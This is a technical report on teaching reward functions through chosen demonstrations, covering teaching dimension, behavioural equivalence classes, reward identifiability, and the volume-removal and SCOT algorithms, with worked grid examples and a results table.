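# Teaching a reward function with well-chosen demonstrations: teaching dimension, optimal teaching sets and human teachers

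## Background: choosing examples for a learner, and learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, from demonstrations of behaviour. Demonstrations are pairs of a state and the action someone took in it, and they often form a whole path from a start to a goal. For example, a program could use IRL to infer how much a person values shade over a short walk from the fact that they took the long way round through a park. Usually, the demonstrations are whatever the person happened to do. This report covers the case where a teacher already knows the reward function and chooses demonstrations to convey it, using as few as possible.

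Teaching a reward function through demonstrations draws on two lines of research. One began around 1990 in computational learning theory, with the question of how many well-chosen examples it takes to identify a rule. The other is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) combined the two. According to the paper, the theory of optimal teaching had previously dealt only with classification.

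### Teaching by chosen examples

In a simpler problem than learning a reward, a learner has to sort objects into two kinds. It starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of all sorting rules that might be right, and the teacher knows which of them is the target. An example is an object with its correct label. A consistent learner always chooses a rule in the class that agrees with every example so far, but the definition doesn't specify which one it prefers if several do. A teaching set is a set of examples that eliminates every rule in the class except the target, so every consistent learner who sees it chooses the target.

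Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, arrived at this idea independently. Shinohara and Miyano call such a set a key. Goldman and Kearns named the measure that stuck, the teaching dimension of a class H:

$$TD(H) = \max_{h \in H} \; \min \{\, |T| : T \text{ is a teaching set for } h \,\}$$

The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most examples. Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for every consistent learner, which prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in which the choice of objects alone identifies the target rule.

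The usual illustration is a row of numbers. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) takes the integers 1 to 10 and the eleven rules of the form "everything from θ upwards is positive", with θ anywhere from 1 to 11. If the target is θ = 9, the two examples "8 is negative" and "9 is positive" are enough to identify it. The first eliminates every threshold at 8 or below, and the second eliminates every threshold at 10 or above. At the ends of the row one example is enough, since "10 is negative" leaves only θ = 11. The teaching dimension of the class is 2, and it would still be 2 with a million numbers.

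A learner that has to ask for its labels (an active learner) needs more examples than one with a teacher. Its best plan is to ask about the middle of the remaining range, which halves the range each time. A row of n numbers therefore takes about log₂ n questions, which is 4 for ten numbers, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. A learner that gets its examples at random needs far more. To locate a threshold inside the row, it has to draw both numbers next to the threshold. On average, it takes n/2 draws to get one of them and another n to get the other, for a total of 15 draws for ten numbers and 1,500 for a thousand. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, make the same comparison on the continuous interval from 0 to 1, where the learner need only come close to the threshold. They report that an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 random examples, about 10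 questions, or 2 examples from a teacher.

More generally, Goldman and Kearns prove that no learner can identify every rule in a class with fewer such questions than the teaching dimension, because the questions and their answers would themselves form a teaching set. The size of a computed teaching set is therefore also a lower bound on the number of questions an active learner needs.

Teaching sets can still be large. If at most one of n switches is broken, a teacher can convey that switch 7 is broken with one example, but must show all n to convey that they all work, because any switch left out might be the broken one. Goldman and Kearns use a class with exactly this structure to illustrate the worst case, in which the teaching dimension is one less than the number of rules in the class. If the rule that all switches work is removed, so that the learner knows from the outset that one is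 broken, the teaching dimension drops to 1. Most of the n examples are needed only for exactness, since a learner that picked any rule in the class without seeing an example would be wrong about at most two switches. Shinohara and Miyano built a very similar class to prove that random examples can be enough to learn a rule approximately even when no modest number of chosen examples teaches it exactly.

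Rectangles on a grid fall in between. Goldman and Kearns show that a box in d dimensions takes 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners, labelled as inside, and one point just beyond each face, labelled as outside. A two-dimensional rectangle therefore takes six examples, however large the grid. The number of examples depends on how many boundaries the teacher must fix, and much the same is true for rewards.

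Finding the smallest set of examples that together rule out every wrong rule is a separate difficulty. Each example rules out some of the wrong rules, so this is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast exact method for it. But a greedy procedure that always picks the example eliminating the most remaining wrong rules gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

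### Machine teaching as an optimisation problem

The teaching dimension presumes very little about the learner. Most actual learning programs do more than discard rules: they pick one model by some criterion. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, takes the learner's algorithm as given and treats teaching as the inverse of learning. The algorithm is fixed, so is the model it ought to end up with, and the unknown is the training data. Zhu and colleagues state the problem in several forms, and the one that matters most for rewards is

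$$\min_D \; \text{Cost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Error}(\hat\theta) \le \varepsilon, \quad \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

Here D is the data, θ̂ is the model the learner builds from D, and ε is the largest error the teacher will accept. The cost is often just the number of examples, but it can also reflect that some examples are harder than others for a human student to absorb. The teaching dimension of a single target is a special case, in which the cost is the number of examples and the error is zero if the target is the only rule consistent with them and infinite otherwise.

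The teacher can also minimise the learner's error within a fixed limit on teaching effort, or minimise the sum of error and effort. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, a 2013 paper, takes the second approach and includes a case in which the best choice is not to teach at all.

When the row of integers is replaced by a continuous line, the number of examples needed depends heavily on the learner. Liu and Zhu point out that for a learner that only discards rules, no finite set singles out one threshold, because an interval of candidates always remains between the nearest negative and the nearest positive example, so the teaching dimension is infinite. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that places its boundary midway between the nearest opposite examples, learns the same threshold exactly from two examples. A figure for how few examples suffice is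 therefore hard to interpret without knowing which learner it is for and how much error it allows.

A teacher who already knows the target may still need examples to convey it. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who can tell three kinds of rock apart but cannot put that boundary directly into a student's head, and so has to pick samples. In another of their cases, which is closer to teaching a reward, a person knows exactly which facts to extract from web pages and can point to good examples, but cannot write down the model a machine would need. Someone who knows how a household robot ought to behave, but not as a list of numbers, is in much the same position. Such a person would have to choose examples by judgement, because the optimisation above needs the target in a form that a computer can use.

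### Learning a reward from behaviour

The standard model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken in it;
- a reward function R;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1;
- a distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Its return is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. An optimal policy is one with the highest return. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward, while IRL infers a reward from the actions of a good policy.

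Nearly all the work on teaching rewards assumes that the reward is linear. Each state s has a list of features φ(s), such as whether a square on a map is shaded, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). The learner has to find the weights w, which set how much each feature counts. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption unrestrictive because a feature can be any complicated function of the state. That is fair as long as someone has already included every feature that matters.

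Linearity simplifies the return of a policy π a great deal. Define the discounted feature counts as the expected total of each feature along the policy's path, with later steps weighted less:

$$\mu_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\Big|\; \pi\Big], \qquad \text{return}(\pi) = w \cdot \mu_\pi$$

With five features, a policy's return depends on five counts and five weights and on nothing else.

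Cakmak and Lopes give the example of a map on which a traveller likes to go through shaded areas on the way to a target. To use invented numbers, suppose that a shaded road from start A reaches the target in five squares and an open road reaches it in three, that every square crossed carries a penalty, and that γ is 0.9. The discounted count of shaded squares on the shaded road is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.10. The discounted count of open squares on the open road is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the traveller takes the shaded road, then 4.10 times the penalty for a shaded square can be no more than 2.71 times the penalty for an open one. This single demonstration therefore implies that the penalty for an open square is at least one and a half times the penalty for a shaded one.

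The general rule is the same comparison made at every step. If an optimal teacher takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good as every alternative b, so

$$w \cdot \mu^{(s,a)} \ge w \cdot \mu^{(s,b)} \quad \text{for every action } b$$

where μ with the superscript (s, a) stands for the feature counts that follow from taking a in s and keeping to the teacher's policy afterwards. Each inequality strikes out some of the possible weights, just as each labelled number in the row struck out some of the possible thresholds.

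The inequalities the learner gets depend on where the walk begins, even when the same traveller behaves perfectly well from each start. On Cakmak and Lopes's map, a demonstration from start A, along the shaded road, best conveys the preference for shade. A demonstration from start C would show only a preference between road lengths, and one from start B would reveal nothing.

A teacher of rewards has less freedom than a teacher of thresholds, who can label any number in the row. In the basic setting, the teacher picks a starting point and, where several actions are equally good, which of them to take. The optimal policy determines the rest of the demonstration. If no starting point on the map forces a choice between shade and distance, no demonstration there can show how the two compare. But one path can provide many comparisons, one for each action not taken at each step. Brown and Niekum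 therefore allow the size of a demonstration set to be counted in either state-action pairs or whole paths. Following Zhu's form, they seek the smallest set from which the learner infers weights whose optimal policy loses at most ε of return under the teacher's reward. They measure error in lost return rather than distance between weights because infinitely many reward functions fit any one policy.

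### What the teacher has to know

To do this, the teacher must know the target reward's actual weights and something about the learner. The teacher must also know the environment, including its transition probabilities and discount factor, in order to compute the optimal policy and the feature counts of the actions that policy does not take.

How much the teacher must know about the learner depends on the setting. In Goldman and Kearns's, the teacher needs to know only the hypothesis class and that the learner is consistent. A teacher who solves Zhu's problem for a particular algorithm can often use fewer examples, but the learner may learn the wrong model if the teacher is wrong about the algorithm. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the learner fits a line through the origin, y = θx, by ridge regression, which pulls the estimated slope towards zero with a strength λ. The target slope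 is 1. A teacher who believes that λ is 1 gives the point (1, 2) to offset the pull, and a learner with λ = 1 arrives at a slope of 1. If λ is really 2, the same point yields a slope of 2/3. When the teacher knows the method but is unsure of λ, no finite set of examples can guarantee the exact slope, though the teacher may be able to narrow λ down by asking the learner for predictions during teaching.

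When the learner is human, the algorithm is at best a rough model of the learner's mind. Zhu thinks a "good enough" model will do, and reports an experiment in which people learned a threshold halfway along a line. Those who trained on a set computed from a cognitive model scored 72.5% on a later test, against 69.8% for those who trained on random examples. The difference was statistically significant, but the benefit was much smaller than the thousand-to-two ratio the mathematics gives for an ideal learner.

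Two questions follow for rewards. The first is how few demonstrations are enough for a given environment, reward and learner, which can be studied with proofs and simulations. The second is whether people choose such demonstrations when they teach. This can't be settled by mathematics, because a person can know that shade is worth a detour and still choose a poor demonstration, such as a walk that starts at B.

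## What it means to have taught a reward

A teacher who picks demonstrations has to know when the learner has seen enough. When teaching a threshold in a row of numbers, the teacher can stop once only one rule fits the examples. Demonstrations can't narrow the possibilities to a single reward function, because many different reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the rewards that remain. A teacher therefore has to aim for less than the exact reward, and how much less depends on what the learner will use the reward for.

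An example from Brown and Niekum is small enough to work through by hand. It is a grid of six cells:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | goal (white) | grey | white |
| **bottom** | white | white | white |

An agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of w₀ for each step in a white cell and w₁ for each step in the grey one. The goal counts as white, and the walk ends there. The discount factor is 0.9. Under the teacher's optimal policy, the agent avoids the grey cell. From the top right it goes down, left, left and up, although the route through the grey cell takes only two moves.

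### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

If every cell is worth zero, every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal, so the all-zero reward fits any demonstration. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner can exclude this reward by assuming that the teacher takes every optimal action some of the time, since an action the teacher never takes must then be worse. But a handful of demonstrations can't establish that the teacher never takes a particular action.

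Rescaling doesn't change the optimal behaviour either. Every policy's return under weights of (−10, −30) is ten times its return under (−1, −3), so the same policy is best under both.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

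$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each move along a path adds a potential that the next move subtracts, so the potentials cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

For example, let the potential of each cell be minus the number of moves it takes to reach the goal from there. Starting from the top right, the moves of the long route earn extra rewards of −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and the two moves through the grey cell earn 1.1 and 1. After discounting, the extra rewards on each route total 2. Individual moves now have quite different rewards, but the comparison between the routes is unchanged.

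Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that shaping and rescaling are the only such changes that are safe in every environment. In one known environment there is much more room. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the original exactly when there is some function Ψ of the states such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

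with equality for the optimal actions and no others. One can build such a reward by choosing any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the optimal action attains that value and every other action falls short of it by any amount. If each of the four moves from the five cells outside the goal could have its own reward, there would be 20 numbers to learn. Five values and 15 shortfalls, all freely chosen, would determine them. The policy would thus put limits on the rewards without fixing any of them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes the set of possible rewards in essentially this form.

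Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features removes much of this freedom. In the grid, it even eliminates shaping. A cell's reward can't depend on the next move, so all the cells within reach of one another would need the same potential, and the goal fixes that potential at zero. In general, as Skalse and colleagues note, rewards that depend only on the state restrict shaping without eliminating it. In a task that never ends, for example, adding the same constant to every state's reward is a form of shaping and doesn't change the best behavior. But in the grid, adding 2 to the weights (−1, −3) gives (1, −1), and the agent would then do best never to reach the goal. The scale of the grid's two weights and, within limits, their ratio remain open.

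### Policy loss

The lost return by which Brown and Niekum measure a learner's error has a short formula. If the teacher's weights are w* with optimal policy π*, and the learner's are ŵ with optimal policy π̂, then

$$\text{Loss}(w^*, \hat w) = w^* \cdot (\mu_{\pi^*} - \mu_{\hat\pi})$$

The policy loss compares the feature counts of the teacher's and learner's policies using only the teacher's weights, so it measures how much return the learner's policy loses under the teacher's reward. The usual target is a loss of zero, which the learner can reach even with weights quite different from the teacher's.

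The loss is in the units of the teacher's reward, so doubling the teacher's weights doubles the loss for the same mistake. It is also an average over starting states, so a mistake adds nothing to the loss if it is in a cell where no walk begins and that neither policy enters. A loss of zero therefore means that the learner does as well as the teacher from the usual starts, though it may not choose correctly everywhere.

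### The behavioural equivalence class

Collecting the comparisons between each optimal action a and every alternative b over all the states s gives the set of weights under which a policy π is optimal, which Brown and Niekum call its behavioural equivalence class:

$$\text{BEC}(\pi) = \{\, w : w \cdot (\mu_\pi^{(s,a)} - \mu_\pi^{(s,b)}) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } s, \text{ all optimal } a \text{ and all } b \,\}$$

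The difference in brackets is a fixed vector with one number per feature. Requiring its dot product with w to be at least zero restricts w to a half-space bounded by a plane through the origin. The class is the intersection of all these half-spaces, which is a cone with its tip at the origin. Multiplying any member by a positive number gives another member, which is the rescaling ambiguity again.

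A set of demonstrations D gives only the comparisons for the states and actions that appear in it. The resulting region, BEC(D|π), is the intersection of fewer half-spaces, so it contains the class of the full policy and may be much larger. Good demonstrations shrink the region until it equals that class, and Brown and Niekum's algorithm, set cover optimal teaching (SCOT), searches for a small set that does this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) is part of a line of IRL research that works with the whole region of possible rewards, called the feasible reward set, instead of selecting the single most likely reward.

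In the six-cell grid, two inequalities define the class. One comes from the cell below the goal, where the teacher goes straight up. The agent could instead bump into the wall once and then go up, which would add one more white cell to the total:

$$w_0 + 0.9\,w_0 \ge w_0 + 0.9\,w_0 + 0.81\,w_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_0 \le 0$$

If white cells had a positive reward, dawdling would pay. The other inequality comes from the top right cell, where the long route must be at least as good as the route through the grey cell:

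$$(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4)\, w_0 \;\ge\; (1 + \gamma^2)\, w_0 + \gamma\, w_1$$

Subtracting (1 + γ²)w₀ from both sides and dividing by γ gives

$$(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3)\, w_0 \ge w_1$$

and with γ = 0.9 the bracket is 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539. The teacher's detour therefore shows that a step in the grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a step in a white one. Brown and Niekum report that all the other comparisons in the grid follow from these two.

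Suppose the teacher instead starts in the bottom right cell, walks left along the bottom row and goes up to the goal. From the bottom middle cell, going up through the grey cell would have reached the goal in the same number of moves. The two routes differ in one cell, so the comparison gives only w₀ ≥ w₁, which allows the two weights to be equal. Together with w₀ ≤ 0, this is the region that Brown and Niekum give for their less informative demonstration.

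Weights of (−1, −2) fit this demonstration, since −1 is at most 0 and −2 is less than −1. But a learner with these weights would take the wrong route from the top right, because they give the long route a return of −4.10 and the route through the grey cell a return of −3.61. If the teacher's weights are (−1, −3), the same routes have returns of −4.10 and −4.51, so the learner loses 0.41 each time it starts there. If they are (−1, −10), the loss is 6.71. Measured by angle in the plane of the two weights, the weaker demonstration leaves a wedge of 45 degrees, and the class of the full policy takes up only 21.5 of them. The weights in the rest of the wedge, slightly more than half of it, lead the learner through the grey cell.

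Brown and Niekum point out that a single demonstration from the top right cell to the goal narrows the possible rewards to the same class as the full policy does. Adding the walk along the bottom row afterwards would not narrow them further. As on Cakmak and Lopes's map, the difference in what the two demonstrations teach comes only from where they start.

But the learner needs to see the whole walk. The formula for the class assumes that the agent follows the teacher's policy after every alternative action, so the first move alone, down from the top right, implies both inequalities. The teacher can calculate this because it knows the policy, but a learner that has seen only the first move has to work out the best continuation for each candidate reward. An agent can stay in white cells forever just as well if it starts by moving down. Weights of (1, −1), which reward staying there, would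 therefore also fit the first move, and only the final step into the goal rules them out.

Another gap is that weights at the edge of the class can make worse policies optimal alongside the teacher's. Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the class give zero policy loss unless the reward is constant across all states, but Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a similar white and grey grid to show that membership doesn't quite guarantee this. In the six-cell grid, weights of (0, −1) satisfy both inequalities and give a reward that isn't constant, and the teacher's policy is optimal under them. But so is every policy that stays off the grey cell, including one that wanders among the white cells for ever. Under the teacher's weights of (−1, −3), endless wandering has a return of −10, which is 5.90 worse than the long route from the top right.

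Brown, Schneider and colleagues therefore define a stricter set, the aligned reward set, which contains only rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal under the teacher's reward. In the six-cell grid, this makes both inequalities strict. Demonstrations of single actions can't enforce strictness, because seeing the teacher take one action doesn't show that another would have been worse. A learner can avoid the edges through its own rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. With Ng and Russell's heuristics, for example, the learner looks for a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible.

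### Same policy, same ranking or same reward

Two learners can both have zero policy loss and still act differently when the task changes. Suppose one has inferred weights of (−1, −2.6) for white and grey cells, and the other (−1, −50). Both go round the grey cell from every start. Their owner then forbids them to use the bottom row. From the top right, they must now either go through the grey cell or stay where they are for ever, at a return of −10. Going through has a return of −4.15 under the first learner's weights and −46.81 under the second's, so the first goes through and the second stays. The better choice changes when grey is 9.1 times as bad as white, and no demonstration of optimal behaviour in the original grid can show whether the teacher's own ratio is above or below 9.1.

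Having the *same policy here* is thus enough for a learner that has to do this task, in this environment, with a planner that finds the best policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish imitating a person from understanding what that person wants. For imitation, the inferred preferences needn't be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the imitation, but for understanding they must be as faithful as possible. Skalse and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so even for imitation it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. A learner that can't find the best policy needs to know how the teacher would rank the others.

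The *same ranking of all policies* is a much stronger target. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by positive scaling, shaping and what the paper calls S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 0 for both has the same effect on every policy's return as +1 for one and −1 for the other. A learner with the right ranking can choose well from any restricted list of policies in the same environment, and if it plans poorly, the only errors come from its planning.

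Changing the grey cell's reward from −2.6 to −50 fails this condition. The best policy stays the same only because the grey cell was already bad enough to avoid. Subtracting the same 47.4 from the grey cell's reward would change the behaviour of a teacher who didn't mind that cell. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), an addition that preserves the optimal policies for every possible original reward also preserves the whole ranking.

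The *same reward up to scale* is stricter still, since it excludes shaping and redistribution. In the six-cell grid it coincides with the same ranking, because neither is possible with two weights. Elsewhere the difference matters to anyone who wants to interpret the reward, because a shaped reward can give a large bonus to a move that the teacher doesn't care about in itself. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) searches the shaped versions of a reward for one that is easier to understand. A learner that has the reward up to scale can work out which trade-offs the teacher would accept, such as three white cells for one grey one, and can plan for settings where actions have different effects. But it lacks the reward's unit, so it needs more information to weigh the teacher's dislike of grey cells against the cost of electricity or another person's wishes.

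Optimal demonstrations in a single environment, however many there are, achieve only the first of these targets. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, find that even unlimited feedback of other kinds leaves some ambiguity when it comes from one environment, so they teach across several.

Oddly, a teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more. IRL often assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

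$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

Here Q* is the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. With β = 1 and weights of (−1, −2.6), a demonstrator in the top right cell would step into the grey cell almost as often as it would step down. With (−1, −50), it would almost never step into the grey cell. How often the demonstrator makes a mistake therefore shows how bad the mistake is. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data from such a demonstrator, with β known, determine the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which is enough to rank all policies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a related result to continuous states and actions.

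This depends on the learner having the right model of the mistakes, and Skalse and Abate doubt that any simple model fits human behaviour. It also takes a great many demonstrations, because the learner has to estimate frequencies. A teacher who shows a few flawless walks doesn't provide that information. If the learner treats those walks as ordinary good behaviour, they can convey at most the right policy for the environment where they were given.

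## Computing a small set of demonstrations

Demonstrations of optimal behaviour in one environment can at best narrow the possible weights to the behavioural equivalence class, the cone of weights under which the teacher's policy is optimal. In the six-cell grid, a single walk is enough to do this and is easy to find by eye. A 9×9 grid has 81 starting cells and so about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of starts. A teacher who tried them all would have to run an IRL program on each set.

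Two algorithms avoid this search. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm measures how much of the space of weights each demonstration rules out. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, lists the inequalities that define the class and looks for demonstrations that imply them. Both are greedy. At each step they add the demonstration that contributes most, and they never remove one.

### Removing volume

Cakmak and Lopes give every weight the same upper and lower bound, so that the possible weights fill a cube, or a square if there are only two features. The program scatters N random points over the cube and counts how many satisfy every inequality that the demonstrations D imply:

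$$\text{remaining volume}(D) \approx \frac{\text{number of points that satisfy all the inequalities}}{N}$$

This Monte Carlo estimate replaces a difficult volume calculation with a count of random points. For each possible start, the program counts how many points would remain after the teacher's walk from there, and it picks the start that leaves the fewest. If the teacher has several equally good routes from that start, the program samples some of them and shows the one that leaves the fewest points. It repeats this until the remaining volume falls below a threshold the user sets.

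In the six-cell grid, with both weights between −1 and 1, the walk along the bottom row leaves 12.5% of the square and the walk from the top right leaves 4.9%. Out of 1,000 random points in the square, about 125 would remain after the first walk alone and about 49 after the second alone, so the program would choose the walk from the top right. The bottom-row walk would then remove no more points.

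Cakmak and Lopes ran the algorithm on four navigation tasks. In the first two, a robot has to reach a star across light and dark squares. When both kinds of square cost the same, the algorithm chooses a single walk from the furthest square that has two equally long routes to the star. When dark squares cost more, it moves the start to the point where the long light route is only just worth taking. This resembles teaching a threshold, where the best examples lie right next to the boundary. The other two tasks have a star and a diamond as alternative targets, and the algorithm chooses starts near the point where both are equally attractive. These tasks need more than one walk, because a walk to the star could also mean that the robot wants to avoid the diamond.

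In simulation, the learner was an IRL program and every demonstration followed the optimal policy, so only the choice of starts varied. With random starts, the learner needed on average about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well as it did with chosen starts on the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. Two maps with three features each are a narrow basis for a general figure. They also favor chosen starts, since only a few starts on them force a choice that reveals much about the reward. Cakmak and Lopes also turned the idea into instructions for human teachers and tested them in a user study.

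The paper also proves a guarantee for the greedy choice. The proof relies on submodularity, which here means that a demonstration never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. For any fixed number of demonstrations, the greedy set removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of that size removes. (The paper states the inequality for the negative of the remaining volume. Read literally, that would mean the greedy set leaves less volume than the best one, so the bound makes sense only for the volume removed.) This guarantee is weak for teaching, because if the best three demonstrations remove 99% of the cube, the greedy three could still leave 37% of it.

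Brown and Niekum identify further problems with the threshold. It is set on volume, while the teacher wants low policy loss, and no fixed rule connects the two. A threshold of 1% would never stop the program in the six-cell grid, where even perfect teaching leaves 4.9% of the volume. In an environment that needs several demonstrations, a threshold that is too high stops the program too early.

A more serious fault appears when two actions in the same state are equally good. Suppose a robot can cross grass, gravel or mud, and at some fork the teacher is indifferent between a route over one square of grass and a route over one square of gravel. Showing the first route implies that grass is at least as good as gravel, and showing the second implies the reverse. Together they confine the weights to the plane where grass and gravel are equal. A plane has no volume, so a random point almost never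 lands on it, the count drops to zero, and the program stops. But neither route crossed mud, so its weight could still be anything.

The greedy rule makes this false zero more likely. Once the program has shown one of two tied actions, it always shows the other next, because no other demonstration can reduce the count as far. Brown and Niekum give a grid in which the program does this and reports no remaining uncertainty, although the learner has seen no evidence of how red squares compare with grey ones and no walk from the top right cell. The fault occurs only when the tied actions have different feature counts. If both routes cross the same mix of squares, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and removes nothing.

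The count can also reach zero without a tie because too few points were sampled. With eight features, knowing only the order of the weights leaves 1/40,320 of the cube, so only two or three of 100,000 random points would remain. One more demonstration could easily remove those, and the program then couldn't distinguish useful demonstrations from useless ones. Sampling more points helps only up to a limit, because the region shrinks very quickly as the number of features grows.

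### Covering the half-spaces

SCOT doesn't estimate volumes. It works directly with the half-spaces that define the equivalence class, in five steps.

1. Find the optimal policy for the teacher's weights, and calculate the feature counts that follow from each action in each state. The counts obey a simple recursion, μ^(s,a) = φ(s) + γ E[μ^(s′)], where s′ is the next state and μ^(s′) stands for the counts from there on under the teacher's policy. Once the policy is known, they are the solution of a set of linear equations.
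2. Write down the half-space for every comparison, scale the vectors to the same length, and delete duplicates and empty comparisons.
3. Delete every half-space that follows from the others.
4. Generate the teacher's walk from each possible start, or several walks if the policy has ties, and note which of the remaining half-spaces each walk supplies.
5. Choose the walk that supplies the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

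The third step uses linear programming, a fast, standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. To test the half-space w · d ≥ 0, the program removes it and finds the smallest value that w · d can take under the remaining constraints. If that value is at least zero, the half-space is redundant and is left out. In the six-cell grid, the five cells outside the goal have three alternative actions each, which gives 15 comparisons, but only two are needed. For example, w₀ ≥ w₁ is redundant because it follows from w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The walk from the top right supplies both, so SCOT picks it and stops.

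Two tied actions don't cause a false zero here, because they add only two opposite half-spaces to the list, and the other half-spaces stay on it until a demonstration supplies them. SCOT needs no threshold, and it always terminates, since in the worst case it shows every candidate demonstration. It solves only one full planning problem, for the teacher's own reward, and never runs the learner.

### The two algorithms compared

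Brown and Niekum compared the algorithms on 20 random 9×9 grids in which each cell had exactly one of eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, so a set of 17 shows the right action in 17 cells. The learner used Bayesian IRL, which weighs candidate rewards by how well they explain the demonstrations, and then acted on the most likely one. For volume removal, Brown and Niekum replaced the threshold with a rule that stopped the program when no further demonstration lowered the estimate.

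| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal, 10⁴ points | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume removal, 10⁵ points | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume removal, 10⁶ points | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume removal, 10⁷ points | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
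| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| Random choice | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

Volume removal produced the smallest sets because it stopped too soon. Even with ten million points and nearly three hours of computation per grid, the learner still had a policy loss of 0.555. The sets grew with the number of points, which suggests that volume removal stopped early mainly because it had too few points, since an exact tie produces a zero however many points are used. A second test, on a 6×6 grid with a policy free of ties, supports this explanation. As the number of features rose, SCOT chose more demonstrations, while the sets from volume removal levelled off and even shrank slightly.

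If redundant half-spaces aren't removed first, SCOT has to show the right action in about 67 of the 81 cells to cover every comparison, even though most of the comparisons are redundant.

Random choice compares better with SCOT than the simulated gains on Cakmak and Lopes's maps would suggest. With random pairs, the learner chose wrongly in about 8 of 81 cells, compared with about half a cell for SCOT, but these mistakes did little harm, as the policy loss was only 0.015. (Brown and Niekum write that they drew 20 random pairs, but their table gives 17.7, probably because of repeats, since 20 random draws from 81 cells hit about 17.8 different cells on average.) They don't report how many random pairs it would take to match SCOT, so we can't confirm an eightfold or sixteenfold reduction in demonstrations from their table. Teaching sets also aren't always very small, as SCOT demonstrated about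 a fifth of the cells in these grids.

### How close SCOT comes to the smallest set

Brown and Niekum claim that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations that fully define the class. This can't be right as stated, because a factor of about 0.63 would mean that SCOT uses fewer demonstrations than the minimum.

The 1 − 1/e figure applies to maximum k-cover, which Feige distinguishes from minimum set cover in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*. In maximum k-cover, the number of sets is fixed and the aim is to cover as many items as possible. The greedy method covers at least 1 − 1/e of what the best choice covers. In minimum set cover, the aim is to cover everything with as few sets as possible. The ratio of the number of sets the greedy method uses to the smallest number possible is at least 1, and it can be as high as about ln n for n items.

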